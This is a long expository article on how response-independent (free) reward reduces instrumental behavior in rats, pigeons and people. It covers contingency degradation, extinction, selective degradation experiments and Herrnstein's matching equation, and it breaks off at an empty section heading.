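# Response-independent reward and the decline of instrumental behavior in animals

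## Instrumental behavior and the ways reward can be made independent of it

Instrumental behavior is behavior an animal performs because of what that behavior has produced before. A rat that presses a lever because pressing has brought food is behaving instrumentally, whereas a dog that salivates at a tone before dinner is not, since the dinner comes whether or not it salivates. Psychologists have studied instrumental behavior for well over a century, mostly by making food depend on a simple action and watching how the animal adapts.

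Response-independent reward, or free reward, is food that comes whatever the animal does. Researchers use it as a control, to learn whether an animal responds because responding earns food or merely because food is present. Clinicians use it to treat harmful behavior and call it noncontingent reinforcement. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review both lines of work and find that they have had little to do with each other. Most animals work less once their reward is free, but they seldom stop at once, and psychologists disagree about why.

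### The lever, the key and the schedule

The modern study of reward began in the 1890s with Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat clawed at a wire loop or a bobbin. Over repeated trials the cats got out faster because they did less useless scratching and mewing. Thorndike's "law of effect" held that an action closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation in which it occurred. *Reward and Punishment*, a textbook chapter by Staddon, explains that Thorndike used an animal's behavior to judge what satisfied it, defining a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. Psychologists now use the term "reinforcer" for an event, such as food, that makes the response it follows more frequent. To avoid a circular definition, they expect an event that reinforces one response to reinforce others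 too.

Most experiments on free reward use a Skinner box, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A rat's box is about 20 cm on a side, with a lever on one wall and an opening into which a feeder drops pellets. A pigeon's box is somewhat larger and has a lighted disk, called the "key", to peck at and a hopper of grain. A computer counts the responses and works the feeder. The animal is usually hungry, and it learns to eat from the feeder before its responses have any effect. Staddon reproduces Skinner's record of one rat on the day its lever first delivered food. The first three presses, spread over an hour and a half, brought food but had no visible effect on the rat. After the fourth, it pressed rapidly.

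A schedule is the rule by which responses earn rewards. A ratio schedule delivers a reward after a certain number of responses. An interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain time has passed, and earlier responses have no effect. That time may be constant (fixed interval) or vary unpredictably around an average (variable interval). Animals respond far more than an interval schedule requires. A pigeon that can earn food once a minute may peck 30 or 40 times in that minute, although one well-timed peck would be enough. Some unnecessary responding is therefore normal even when the reward depends on responding.

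Variable-interval schedules are useful for studying free reward because the rate of reward depends little on the rate of responding when the animal responds often. Suppose the timer makes available at most *a* rewards a minute and the animal responds at random moments, *x* times a minute. The average time between rewards is then 1/*a*, the wait for the timer, plus 1/*x*, the wait for the next response, so the animal collects *ax*/(*a* + *x*) rewards a minute. If *a* is 1, a rat pressing 30 times a minute collects 0.97 rewards a minute, and a rat pressing 10 times a minute collects 0.91. An experimenter can therefore remove the need to press and leave the food supply almost unchanged.

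Researchers usually make reward independent of behavior by delivering it according to time alone. A fixed-time schedule delivers a reward at regular intervals, such as every 60 seconds, and a variable-time schedule delivers one at unpredictable intervals that average, for example, 60 seconds. These schedules match the fixed-interval and variable-interval schedules, except that the animal doesn't have to respond to receive the reward.

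### Contingency

Contingency is the degree to which reward depends on responding. The usual measure, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* applies to human subjects, is a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

To calculate the contingency between responding and reward when an animal can respond at any time, researchers divide the session into short periods and record for each one whether the animal responded and whether a reward came.

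Suppose that in a 20-minute session, or 1,200 seconds, a rat has a 0.05 chance of a pellet in any second with a press and no chance in any second without one. The contingency is the difference between these probabilities, 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. A rat that presses in 600 of the seconds can expect 30 pellets, and one that presses in 300 can expect 15. If the experimenter also delivers a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, the contingency falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rat that presses in 600 seconds can still expect 30 pellets in those seconds, but it can also expect 30 in the seconds without a press. Its expected total is 60 pellets however often it presses.

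The example separates contingency from contiguity, the closeness in time of response and reward. Thorndike's law rests on contiguity, which is unchanged because presses still produce food as often and as promptly as before. But food now also arrives in seconds without a press. If the rat slows down, it must be responding in some way to what happens when it is not pressing, or to the larger amount of food.

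Contingency can also be negative. If the probability of a pellet were 0.08 in a second without a press, the contingency would be −0.03, and each press would reduce the amount of food the rat received on average. In the extreme case, responding cancels food that would otherwise arrive.

On ordinary interval schedules, the measure has the weakness that the probability of a response being rewarded depends on how fast the animal responds, because a slow animal more often finds a reward waiting. It also varies with the length of the periods into which the session is divided. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) removed the dependence on response rate by directly setting the probabilities of reward with and without a response in each second, using 57 rats pressing for water.

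### Three arrangements of free reward

Experimenters make reward free in three ways that writers on the subject sometimes run together.

In the simplest arrangement, free reward replaces earned reward. The animal learns to respond on an interval schedule, and the experimenter then switches it to a time-based schedule with the same spacing between rewards. Responses no longer earn anything, and any reward that follows one does so by chance. In *Some effects of response independent reinforcers in multiple schedules*, Lattal and Maxey (1971) made this switch in one part of a session while rats continued to earn food in the other. The rats pressed less in the part where food had become free.

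Contingency degradation adds free reward to earned reward, as in the worked example. The contingency need not reach zero. Free pellets at 0.02 per second, against 0.05 for a press, would leave it at 0.03. Because the free pellets are also extra food, the animal could be pressing less because it is full. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* deals with this by using two foods. Rats had learned two lever responses, one for grain pellets and the other for chocolate ones, at the probability of 0.05 per second used above. In every session, one kind of pellet then also came free, with a probability of 0.05 for each second without a press. If the lever earned the same kind, pressing made no difference to the supply. If it earned the other kind, pressing was still the only way to get that pellet, though the rat got just as much extra food. If rats slow down only when the pellets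 match, general fullness cannot be the reason. *Controlling one's world* describes the same control for primates that touched a screen for fruit juice.

Experimenters can also hold the total amount of food steady. Staddon describes pigeons on a variable-interval schedule in which half of the rewards begin to arrive without a peck as soon as the timer runs out, while the other half still require one. The birds' food supply hardly changes, but they usually peck more slowly.

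In the remaining arrangement, the lever's schedule is unchanged, but a dish of the same food stands next to it and the animal may use either. Working for food while the same food is freely available is called contrafreeloading. The food in the dish is free in a looser sense than pellets on a time-based schedule. Those pellets arrive whatever the rat is doing, whereas the food in the dish stays there until the rat walks over and eats it. The lever also still produces food as before, so pressing it remains useful but takes needless work, whereas contingency degradation makes a response less useful or useless. Animals may have quite different reasons for continuing to press in the two cases.

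### Extinction and satiation

Extinction and satiation also reduce responding, and any account of free reward must distinguish them from it. In extinction, the experimenter stops all reward after training. The term also refers to the decline in responding that follows. Satiation is a fall in the value of a reward because the animal has had enough of it. Experimenters usually produce it by feeding the animal before the session, without changing the schedule.

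The comparison of procedures below uses the probabilities from the worked example and assumes a rat that presses in half the seconds of a 20-minute session.

| Procedure | Chance of a pellet in a second with a press | Chance in a second without a press | Contingency | Pellets per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned reward only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 30 |
| Free reward replaces earned reward | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 30 |
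| Free reward added to earned reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| Free food in a dish beside the lever | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 30, plus the dish |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feeding before the session | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 30, for a rat that wants them less |

Contingency is zero both in extinction and when free reward replaces earned reward, but behavior differs somewhat between the two, so contingency cannot be the only influence on it.

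Brackney, Cheung and Sanabria (2017), in *A bout analysis of operant response disruption*, compared free reward, extinction and prefeeding in the same 12 rats. The rats first learned to press for sugar pellets on a schedule in which five presses produced a pellet after a random wait averaging two minutes. Then, for three sessions at a time with ordinary training in between, the experimenters stopped the pellets (extinction), delivered them on a variable-time schedule with the same average wait (free reward), or let the rats eat chow for an hour beforehand (prefeeding).

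All of these treatments lowered the rate of pressing, but in different ways. Rats press in bouts, which in this experiment were about eight to ten quick presses long, with longer pauses between them. A rat can slow down by starting fewer bouts, making each one shorter, or pressing more slowly within it. Brackney and colleagues distinguished these changes by fitting a statistical model to the gaps between presses. In extinction, the rats started bouts less and less often as the first session went on. With free pellets, they kept starting bouts at close to the usual rate, but the bouts became shorter. Prefed rats started fewer bouts from the outset, so they began the session at 18 presses a minute instead of the usual 32, and their pressing then held fairly steady.

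A second experiment, with ten rats of another strain, replicated the result for extinction. Free pellets again tended to shorten bouts, but the effect was not statistically significant. The experiment did not include prefeeding.

Older evidence that free reward differs from extinction comes from what happens when the free reward stops. Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, had two pigeons that pecked a moving dot of light about 250 and 450 times a minute, because food regularly followed the dot. When the dot and the food came independently of each other, pecking fell to between 5 and 15 a minute and stayed there for several sessions. The experimenters then stopped the food. After about a quarter of an hour both birds began to peck fast again, and they averaged 158 and 188 pecks a minute over the session, which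 should not have happened if the free food had already extinguished the pecking. The pecking died away in the sessions that followed. Epstein and Skinner concluded that free food lowers responding without removing the tendency to respond in other conditions.

The effect was less regular in other birds, appearing clearly in one of three pigeons in a second experiment and two of three in a third. The pecks were also not instrumental, since the food had never depended on them. Pigeons will peck at a light that signals food even when pecking cancels the food. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that free reward and extinction are the same thing, but it is only indirect evidence about lever presses that an animal has learned to make for food.

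### The puzzle

Free reward usually lowers responding, often by a lot. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pigeons which had earned food on interval schedules often pecked at close to zero once the same food came free. The decline takes time. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats with intact brains had been pressing about 13 to 16 times a minute, and they stopped only gradually, both when pressing no longer affected the food and when it prevented the food from coming. Some responding often remains, and occasionally free reward doesn't lower it at all. In one experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez discuss, three-month-old infants vocalized about as much when an adult's attention came regardless as when they had to vocalize to get it. Many animals also press a lever for food when they have a full dish of it. *Free food or earned food?* (1997) points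 out that this appears to contradict a basic assumption of most theories of learning and foraging, that animals try to get the most reward for the least effort.

No simple rule explains all of this behavior. An animal that only saved effort would stop pressing as soon as it noticed that presses were useless, and would never leave a full dish to press a lever. Most animals slow down when food is free, which would not happen if every reward strengthened whatever response came just before it, because a busy animal is usually responding when the food arrives.

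Psychologists have offered four main views of how free reward affects responding. One is that animals learn how much difference their actions make to reward, and respond less as that difference shrinks. Another is that the food itself reduces responding, by making the animal less hungry or giving it other things to do, such as eating and waiting at the feeder. A third is that free reward maintains the responding that remains, either by sometimes following an established response by chance or by serving as a cue for it. The last is based on contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even though free food is available. On this view, working gives the animal something that the free food does not, such as information about where else it could eat.

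## The view that animals stop because their actions no longer matter

For many years, learning theorists such as Thorndike and Skinner held that instrumental learning requires only contiguity. On this view, a reward automatically strengthens whatever response came just before it, whether or not the response produced it. The rival view is that animals are sensitive to contingency, the degree to which the reward depends on the response, and respond less as it shrinks.

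Skinner drew support from an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food every 15 seconds whatever they did. Six of the eight birds each developed an odd action and kept repeating it. In Skinner's explanation, which Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) quote, a bird "happens to be executing some response as the hopper appears" and therefore tends to repeat it, so the next delivery is likely to come while the bird is doing the same thing. But when Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment with six pigeons, the only behavior the birds shared by the end was pecking as the food came due. Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, points out that early in training food had followed other actions more often than pecking. If contiguity with food were enough to strengthen an action, those other actions should have become stronger.

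Richard Herrnstein studied the effect of free food on a well-established response. In a 1966 experiment that Scott describes, a pigeon earned food for the first peck after 11 seconds, and later got food every 11 seconds whether or not it pecked. It then pecked less, but still at a substantial rate. Herrnstein argued that pecking was by then the bird's main activity, so the free food usually happened to follow a peck and kept the pecking going.

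Switching to free food weakens contiguity as well as contingency, so the decline in pecking does not refute the contiguity view. When a pigeon earns its food, the food arrives at the moment of a peck, but a clock delivers it some time after the last peck. If a bird pecks at random moments, 30 times a minute, that gap averages two seconds, and if it slows to 10 pecks a minute, the gap grows to six. Each slowing makes the next reward less effective, so pecking could decline without the bird learning that pecks are useless. Scott observes that the weaker contingency would explain the same decline. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to lower the contingency without changing contiguity.

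### Hammond's experiment

Robert Rescorla had already done this in classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. Scott recounts the experiment, published in 1968. Some rats received electric shocks only while a tone was sounding. Others received shocks at that same rate during both the tone and the silence. Tone and shock coincided equally often for both groups, but only the first group came to fear the tone. In a second experiment, fear grew with the difference between the probabilities of shock with and without the tone.

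A lever press is harder to study this way because the rat, and not the experimenter, decides when it occurs. Hammond solved part of the problem by fixing the chance of water for each second with a press and for each second without one, though nothing marked the seconds for the rat. All the rats began on a high positive contingency, with no free water, and Hammond then moved them to a weaker positive, a zero or a negative one. Scott reports the probabilities:

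| Chance of water with a press / without one, at first | After the change | New contingency | Effect on pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 | Large fall, though some pressing remained |
| 0.05 / 0 | 0 / 0.05 | −0.05 | Much larger fall than at zero |
| 0.12 / 0 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.04 | Smaller fall than at zero |
| 0.12 / 0 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0 | Significantly larger fall than at 0.04, though the groups overlapped considerably |

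Hammond argued that the fall in pressing at zero contingency cannot be extinction, because water was just as likely after a second with a press as it had been in training. On the contiguity view, the rats should therefore not have slowed down.

An obvious objection is that the rats at zero contingency also got more water and may simply have been less thirsty. But the rats with a negative contingency pressed much less than those at zero contingency, even though they could never expect more water, because each second with a press brought none. Thirst cannot explain that difference, but contiguity can, since their presses no longer produced any water. A critic could therefore still explain all of Hammond's results by using satiation for the first comparison and contiguity for the second.

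Hammond also questioned what counts as not responding. The procedure treats five quiet seconds as five separate occasions of not pressing, and it isn't clear that a rat divides time this way. Scott adds that the experimenter can't guarantee what the rat experiences. A rat that presses in every second never discovers that water also comes without pressing, whatever probability the computer uses.

Scott avoided the second difficulty by making reward depend on the direction in which a rat pushed a joystick. A push counted as correct if it was closer to a target direction than a set proportion of the rat's recent pushes. The standard rose as the rat improved, so the share of correct pushes stayed about constant. Scott rewarded only correct pushes on some trials and ignored direction on others. The more often direction mattered, the more closely the rats' pushes gathered around the target. But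 a contiguity theorist would also expect this, because ignoring direction meant rewarding some pushes away from the target.

In an earlier study with the same joystick, Davis and Platt (1978) found a result that is harder to explain by contiguity. When reward did not depend on direction, rats did not come to favor the directions they initially preferred any more strongly. Reward followed those directions most often, so contiguity should have strengthened them. However, the finding concerns which form of a response a rat learns, not whether it gives up a response that has become useless.

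Alcalá, Márquez and colleagues (2023), in *Time Allocation of Responding or Not-Responding in a Contingency Degradation Procedure*, repeated Hammond's procedure with ten rats, again using water as the reward. At first, the rats could get water only by pressing. One group had a 0.2 chance of water in each second with a press and pressed about 30 times a minute, while the other had a 0.12 chance and pressed about 20 times. The experimenters then made water equally likely in seconds without a press. Pressing dropped abruptly in the first session after this change, then stayed fairly steady at a lower level. Both groups' pressing rates fell by the same proportion.

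The groups differed at an intermediate stage, when the contingency was 0.04 for both. One group had a 0.12 chance of water for pressing and 0.08 for not pressing, while the other had 0.2 and 0.16. The rats with the higher probabilities slowed down more. Alcalá and colleagues suggest that rats may follow the ratio of the probabilities instead of the difference between them, since 0.16 is proportionally closer to 0.2 than 0.08 is to 0.12.

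But their measure does not separate these rules. If a rat's rate of pressing is proportional to *u* − *v*, where *u* is the chance of water with a press and *v* is the chance without one, then the rat should keep (*u* − *v*)/*u*, or 1 − *v*/*u*, of its original pressing, because *v* was zero in training. That fraction is one third for the rats with 0.12 and 0.08, and one fifth for the rats with 0.2 and 0.16. The difference between the probabilities thus correctly predicts a larger fall in the 0.2 and 0.16 group, because that group started from a higher contingency.

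Alcalá and colleagues also propose that rats need no notion of contingency and may just divide their time between pressing and not pressing in proportion to the rewards each brings. In the stages with free water, the share of time the rats spent pressing closely followed the share of rewards they got from pressing, with a slope of 0.95 on logarithmic scales, where 1 would be an exact match. At zero contingency, though, the schedule produces such a match at any rate of pressing. For example, a rat that presses in a fifth of the seconds will get about a fifth of its water in those seconds. The match therefore can't explain why the rats slowed down. Alcalá and colleagues call the analysis provisional and say it needs testing with more combinations of probabilities.

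### Two levers and two foods

Experimenters control for satiation with selective degradation, the two-lever, two-food design used in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*. The rats had separate daily sessions with the grain lever and the chocolate lever, and received free pellets of the same kind in both. After five days, and again after ten, the experimenters presented both levers together for five minutes and delivered no pellets.

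If the free pellets are grain, general fullness and the time the rat spends eating should reduce pressing on both levers. Contiguity should not produce a difference between the levers either, since presses on both still produce pellets as before. But the contingency is now 0 for the grain lever and still 0.05 for the chocolate lever. If the rat slows down mainly on the grain lever, it must be sensitive to which food has become free.

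Natsheh and Shiflett (2015), in *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, found this pattern in 17 Wistar–Kyoto rats, an ordinary laboratory strain. The rats trained for ten days, until a pellet required 20 presses on average. Then, for four or five days, they had two 20-minute sessions a day, one with each lever, and received free pellets of one kind. The next day, the experimenters offered both levers for ten minutes without food. The rats made a significantly smaller share of their presses on the lever whose food had been free (*p* = 0.001).

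Selective degradation rules out a general loss of appetite, but not satiety for one food. An animal that has eaten a lot of grain may lose interest in grain and still want chocolate. *A Closer Look* provides evidence that this kind of satiety can reduce lever pressing. Before introducing any free pellets into the sessions, the experimenters gave the rats an hour's unlimited access to one kind of pellet. The rats then pressed less on the lever for that kind than on the other lever. A rat that kept finding free grain pellets in the feeder might press the grain lever less for the same reason, without learning anything about the contingency.

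The test without food makes this explanation much less likely. Natsheh and Shiflett tested their rats the day after the last free pellets, when the rats were hungry again and any temporary distaste for one food should have worn off. The rats received no food during the test, so they couldn't get full on one food or discover which lever was still useful. Any difference in pressing had to come from what they had learned on earlier days.

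Several days of extra grain pellets may still have made the rats like grain less in a more lasting way, in which case they would avoid the grain lever even after a night without pellets. An experimenter could check this by offering the rats both kinds of pellet in a bowl and seeing whether they ate less of the kind that had been free.

*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* shows that pressing during the sessions with free food is not sufficient evidence on its own, because it may not match how rats later choose between the levers without food. Some of the rats received a drug that silenced a connection between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. While pellets were still arriving, both treated and untreated rats pressed less on the lever whose food had become free. In the later choice test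 without food, only the untreated rats still pressed that lever less.

### What happens to the knowledge of what a lever earns

If rats slow down because an action no longer matters, their knowledge of what the action produces might also change. Crimmins, Burton and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments in *Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association*. In each, they first delivered one food regardless of what the rats did and confirmed that the rats reduced the response that earned it. They then made one of the foods less attractive and measured which response the rats reduced. A rat that no longer likes grain can selectively avoid the grain lever only if it still connects that lever with grain.

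In the first two experiments the rats had two separate levers, and they still made this connection. They pressed less for a food once it became free, and less still if it also became less attractive. Free reward seemed to reduce their pressing without weakening the association between the response and the food.

Crimmins and colleagues suspected that they had been misled by using separate levers. A rat that has often received grain near the left lever may associate the sight or position of that lever with grain. If grain then becomes unattractive, the rat may stay away from the lever even if it has forgotten what pressing does. So in the third experiment they used a single upright lever that the rat could push to the left for one food and to the right for the other. Since both foods came from the same lever, the rat could not use the lever's appearance or position to predict which food it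 would get.

Animals again made a push less often when the food it earned was also given for free. This time, making that food less attractive did not reduce the push further, whereas pushes for the other food still fell when that food was made less attractive. Crimmins and colleagues concluded that free reward can weaken the association between one response and its food while leaving the association for the other response intact. However, the push for the free food had already declined, which left less room for a further fall.

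The contingency view doesn't depend on this conclusion. In selective degradation, pressing the grain lever still earns grain, so a rat that still connects the lever with grain is correct. But grain now also comes without pressing. A rat could learn this and press less while still remembering accurately what the lever does. Tests that make a food less attractive measure whether the rat knows what a response produces, not whether it knows what would have happened without the response.

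### Animals that fail to slow down

Some animals do not show the effect. Natsheh and Shiflett also tested 11 spontaneously hypertensive rats, a strain used as a model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. These rats did not press significantly less on the lever whose food had been free (*p* = 0.35). A test with so few rats could have missed a small effect, but they did behave significantly differently from the 17 ordinary rats.

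Natsheh and Shiflett's rats may have learned more than their behavior showed. In an earlier choice test, they pressed both levers about equally even after eating their fill of chocolate pellets. When the same rats were given methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, shortly before the test, they favored the lever for grain. They received the drug too late for it to help them learn which lever earned which food, so they must have learned this already without acting on it. Something similar may have happened with the free pellets, but Natsheh and Shiflett did not give the drug in that test. They take the results as a sign that habits control much of these rats' behavior.

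Drug exposure can also have the opposite effect. In *A Closer Look*, rats that had received 15 daily injections of cocaine, followed by a month without the drug, were more sensitive to selective degradation than rats that had received salt water. Earlier studies had found that cocaine makes rats form habits sooner, but most of those studies used simple tasks. The experimenters point out that training with two levers and two foods discourages habits, and that rats trained for a long time on one simple response often become insensitive to changes in contingency.

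Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, removes much of the effect of free reward. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats first learned to press one lever for pellets. Some then received a pellet whenever they had gone 20 seconds without pressing. Each of these rats had a yoked partner that received pellets at the same moments, whether or not it pressed.

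Rats with intact brains gradually stopped pressing, whether pressing prevented food or had no effect on its delivery. Rats with prefrontal damage stopped when pressing prevented food, but they kept pressing when it had no effect, both during the session with free pellets and in a test without food the next day. They had received as much food as the intact rats, so the quantity of food alone was not enough to stop them. Each condition had only six rats with prefrontal damage and eight intact rats.

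In another experiment relevant to the dispute over contiguity, the experimenters gradually lengthened the delay between a press and its pellet from zero to eight seconds. Rats with prefrontal damage adjusted their pressing just as intact rats did, so they were still sensitive to the delay even though they did not respond normally to free pellets. If intact rats slowed down when given free pellets only because pellets no longer followed presses closely, the rats with prefrontal damage should have responded normally to free pellets too.

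The result fits the idea that contingency and contiguity affect behavior through different processes. Pérez and Dickinson build a model on this idea in *A theory of actions and habits*. In their model, one system tracks the correlation between the rates of responding and reward, while another strengthens responses closely followed by reward.

Even when an animal is sensitive to contingency, other factors also influence its behavior. Scott describes a 1975 experiment in which Neffinger and Gibbon trained rats to press a lever to avoid electric shocks and then made the shocks independent of pressing. Half of the rats stopped pressing. The rest kept pressing to some extent as long as there were any shocks, and pressed more when shocks were more frequent, although pressing had no effect on the shocks at any frequency.

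## The view that free reward satisfies the animal or competes with the response

An animal may work less once its reward is free even if it hasn't noticed that its actions no longer matter. Free food could make a rat press less by satisfying its hunger or taking up its time, without the rat ever comparing what happens when it presses with what happens when it doesn't.

### Herrnstein's equation

The best-known account of this kind is an equation that Richard Herrnstein published in 1970. *Sobre a lei do efeito* (Herrnstein, 2008), a Portuguese translation of the 1970 paper, derives it from experiments on choice. Pigeons could peck two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. Together the schedules offered up to 40 rewards an hour, and Herrnstein varied how many came from each key. A bird's share of pecks on a key closely matched the share of its rewards that came from that key,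 so a key that supplied 70 percent of the food received about 70 percent of the pecks. The birds pecked about 100 times for every reward, so the schedules did not force this match. The match depended on a short delay before food could follow a switch between keys. Without the delay, the birds tended to divide their pecks equally, however the food was divided.

Herrnstein then looked for a rule about the rate of pecking on one key that would produce this match. Two rules fitted the two-key data: the rate could be proportional to the rewards from that key, or to that key's share of all the rewards. Both fitted because the total was always about 40 rewards an hour. The first rule fails when a bird has only one key, because doubling the reward does not double the pecking. In experiments that varied the total, more food from one key lowered the rate of pecking on the other, which supports the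 share rule.

With only one key, though, that key's share of the food is always 100 percent, and the bird should peck at the same rate however much food it earns. Herrnstein's answer was that an animal always has something else to do. Even in a bare box a pigeon can scratch an itch, and such activities have their own rewards. Adding them to the total gives the equation

*B* = *kR*/(*R* + *Rₑ*)

Here *B* is the number of responses a minute, and *R* is the number of rewards an hour that the response earns. *Rₑ* is the reward from everything else, expressed as the number of food deliveries an hour that would be worth as much to the animal. The constant *k* is the rate at which the animal would respond if the response were its only source of reward.

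Researchers estimate *k* and *Rₑ*, which they can't observe directly, by measuring how fast an animal responds at several rates of reward and fitting the curve to the results. Herrnstein did this for six pigeons that had earned between 10 and about 300 rewards an hour, and nearly all the measurements lay on or close to the curves. For pigeons in standard boxes, estimates of *Rₑ* usually fall between 1 and 10 rewards an hour.

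Suppose *k* is 100, *R* is 60 and *Rₑ* is 20. The pigeon should peck 100 × 60/80 = 75 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 60 free rewards an hour, *Rₑ* rises to 80 and the rate falls to 100 × 60/140, or about 43. The pigeon slows by more than 40 percent, although its pecks still earn 60 rewards an hour.

The equation also predicts that free food will have a larger effect on a response that earns little. If pecks earned only 20 rewards an hour, the pigeon would begin at 50 pecks a minute, and the same 60 free rewards would reduce the rate to 20, a fall of 60 percent. Herrnstein reports an unpublished experiment by J. A. Nevin that fits this prediction. Four pigeons pecked for food on two variable-interval schedules, averaging one minute and three minutes, with 30 seconds of darkness after each minute of pecking. Nevin varied the food that came in the dark, from none to one delivery every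 ten seconds. The birds pecked less in the light as they got more food in the dark, and the decline was larger on the three-minute schedule. With no food in the dark, they pecked 1.2 times as fast on the one-minute schedule as on the three-minute one, and with the most food they pecked 2.7 times as fast.

The food in the dark took no time away from pecking in the light, so it must have reduced pecking in some other way. Charles Catania had found something similar in three pigeons. One source of food always offered 20 rewards an hour, and Catania varied a second source from 0 to 40. In one version, the birds had to peck repeatedly for the second source. In the other, a light came on when its food was ready, and the birds switched over only to collect it, with about one peck per reward. Pecking for the first source fell almost as much in this version as when the second source required repeated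 pecking. With the values that Herrnstein fitted to these birds (*k* = 75 and *Rₑ* = 9), the equation predicts 52 pecks a minute for the first source when the second offers no food and 22 when it offers 40 rewards an hour.

Hunger also affects *Rₑ*. Because *Rₑ* is measured in food deliveries, a pigeon that comes to value food half as much will find its other activities worth twice as many deliveries. In the first example, *Rₑ* would rise from 20 to 40 and pecking would fall from 75 to 60 a minute. A fall in pecking alone therefore cannot show whether the free food has satisfied the bird or is competing with the response.

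Free food also prompts other behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe nine experiments in which Timberlake and Lucas recorded what pigeons did when food came on a timer. After eating, nearly all the birds turned and circled away from the hopper. They returned partway through the interval between feedings, then stepped about, bobbed their heads or pressed their breasts against the wall around the hopper. Birds that had first learned to peck or turn for food tended to keep doing so once the food was free. Timberlake and Lucas regarded this behavior as a compressed version of how pigeons search for food in the wild. A bird that is circling or pressing against the wall is not pecking a key, so some of the decline in pecking under free food may come from these activities and have little to do with the food that pecking produces.

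### When the response earns nothing

If free food replaces earned food entirely, *R* is zero, and the equation predicts no responding, whatever the value of *Rₑ*. Pigeons in many experiments nearly stopped responding, but the pigeon in Herrnstein's own 1966 experiment and the rats studied by Brackney and colleagues continued to respond.

The equation describes behavior once it has settled, not how long it takes to settle, and Brackney and colleagues gave their rats only three sessions of free food at a time. Herrnstein concedes that an extended form of the equation has trouble with temporary effects. A defender could also argue that *R* is not really zero, because some free rewards follow a response by accident and may count as earned. If 10 of the 60 free rewards an hour in the earlier example followed a response, *R* would be 10, *Rₑ* would be 70 and the animal would respond 12.5 times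 a minute. But then nobody can calculate *R* from the schedule alone, which makes the equation much harder to refute.

The equation does explain why rats slow down in Hammond's procedure at zero contingency. The rule proposed by Alcalá and colleagues, that animals divide their time in proportion to reward, could not explain this because any rate of pressing satisfied it. Herrnstein's extra term counts the reward from other activities. With a probability of 0.05 a second, water comes 180 times an hour, and a rat that presses in half of the seconds gets 90 of these drinks in those seconds. If its other activities are worth another 20 drinks an hour, the 90 are 45 percent of a total of 200, so the rat should press in only 45 percent of the seconds. It then gets 81 of the 200 rewards when it presses, or about 40 percent, and should press less again. Pressing should eventually stop without the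 rat ever learning that it is useless. Hammond's rats slowed down a lot but did not stop.

Selective degradation is harder to explain this way, because *Rₑ* combines all other rewards into one number. Free grain should therefore reduce pressing for chocolate as well as pressing for grain, but rats mainly reduce their pressing on the lever whose food has become free.

### Whether the source of the other reward matters

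In Herrnstein's equation, only the amount of other reward matters, not how the animal gets it. Rachlin and Baum (1972) tested this in *Effects of alternative reinforcement*. Pigeons pecked for food on an unchanging variable-interval schedule. Extra food was sometimes free and sometimes came only if the bird had not pecked for two seconds. As the extra food became more frequent, pecking fell by about the same amount however the birds got it.

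This was a problem for the contingency view. When extra food requires a pause in pecking, each peck postpones the food, so pecking is less useful than when the extra food is free. A pigeon sensitive to this difference should have pecked less when a pause was required.

Imam and Lattal later found that the source of the extra food does matter. In *Effects of alternative reinforcement sources* (1988), they repeated the comparison with pigeons that earned food about once every three minutes. They added an equal amount of food, either free or only when the bird had not pecked for at least two seconds. In most cases, the birds pecked less when the extra food required a pause than when it was free.

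Madden and Perone (2003), in *Effects of alternative reinforcement on human behavior*, found the same in people who worked for points exchangeable for money. People spent less time on the task and more on other things when free points could arrive at any time, and they spent even less time on the task when free points could never come immediately after a response. Madden and Perone conclude that the effect of free reward depends partly on how soon the reward follows a response. The contingency view can also explain the result, since a person who pauses gets the free points sooner. On either account, the total amount of other reward is not enough to predict behavior.

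These experiments also raise a difficulty for the contingency view. Free food on a clock is as likely to come in a second with a peck as in a second without one, so it raises the probability of food by about the same amount in both cases and hardly changes the contingency. If a peck has a 0.05 chance of earning food and free food has a 0.02 chance of arriving in any second, the probability of food is about 0.07 with a peck and 0.02 without one, and the contingency is still about 0.05. In Hammond's procedure, by contrast, the free water came only in seconds without a press.

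Pigeons peck more slowly when free food delivered on a timer is added to the food they earn, as both satiation and competition predict. If they followed the difference between the probability of food with a peck and without one, they would keep pecking at their old rate. Defenders of the contingency view could reply that animals follow the ratio between the two probabilities, as Alcalá and colleagues suggested for rats. The ratio does change here, because the pigeons can now get food without pecking, which was impossible before.

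Extra food can also raise the rate of pecking. Green (1975), in *Economic and biological influences on a pigeon's key peck*, trained pigeons on two alternating schedules that each rewarded pecks about every two minutes, and added free food to one of them. When the schedules alternated every 16 minutes, all the birds pecked more slowly on the schedule with free food. When they alternated every eight seconds, all the birds pecked much faster on that schedule. Neither satiation nor competition predicts this increase. It probably occurs because pigeons tend to peck at signals for food, especially when the signal lasts only a few seconds.

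### Free food as unearned income

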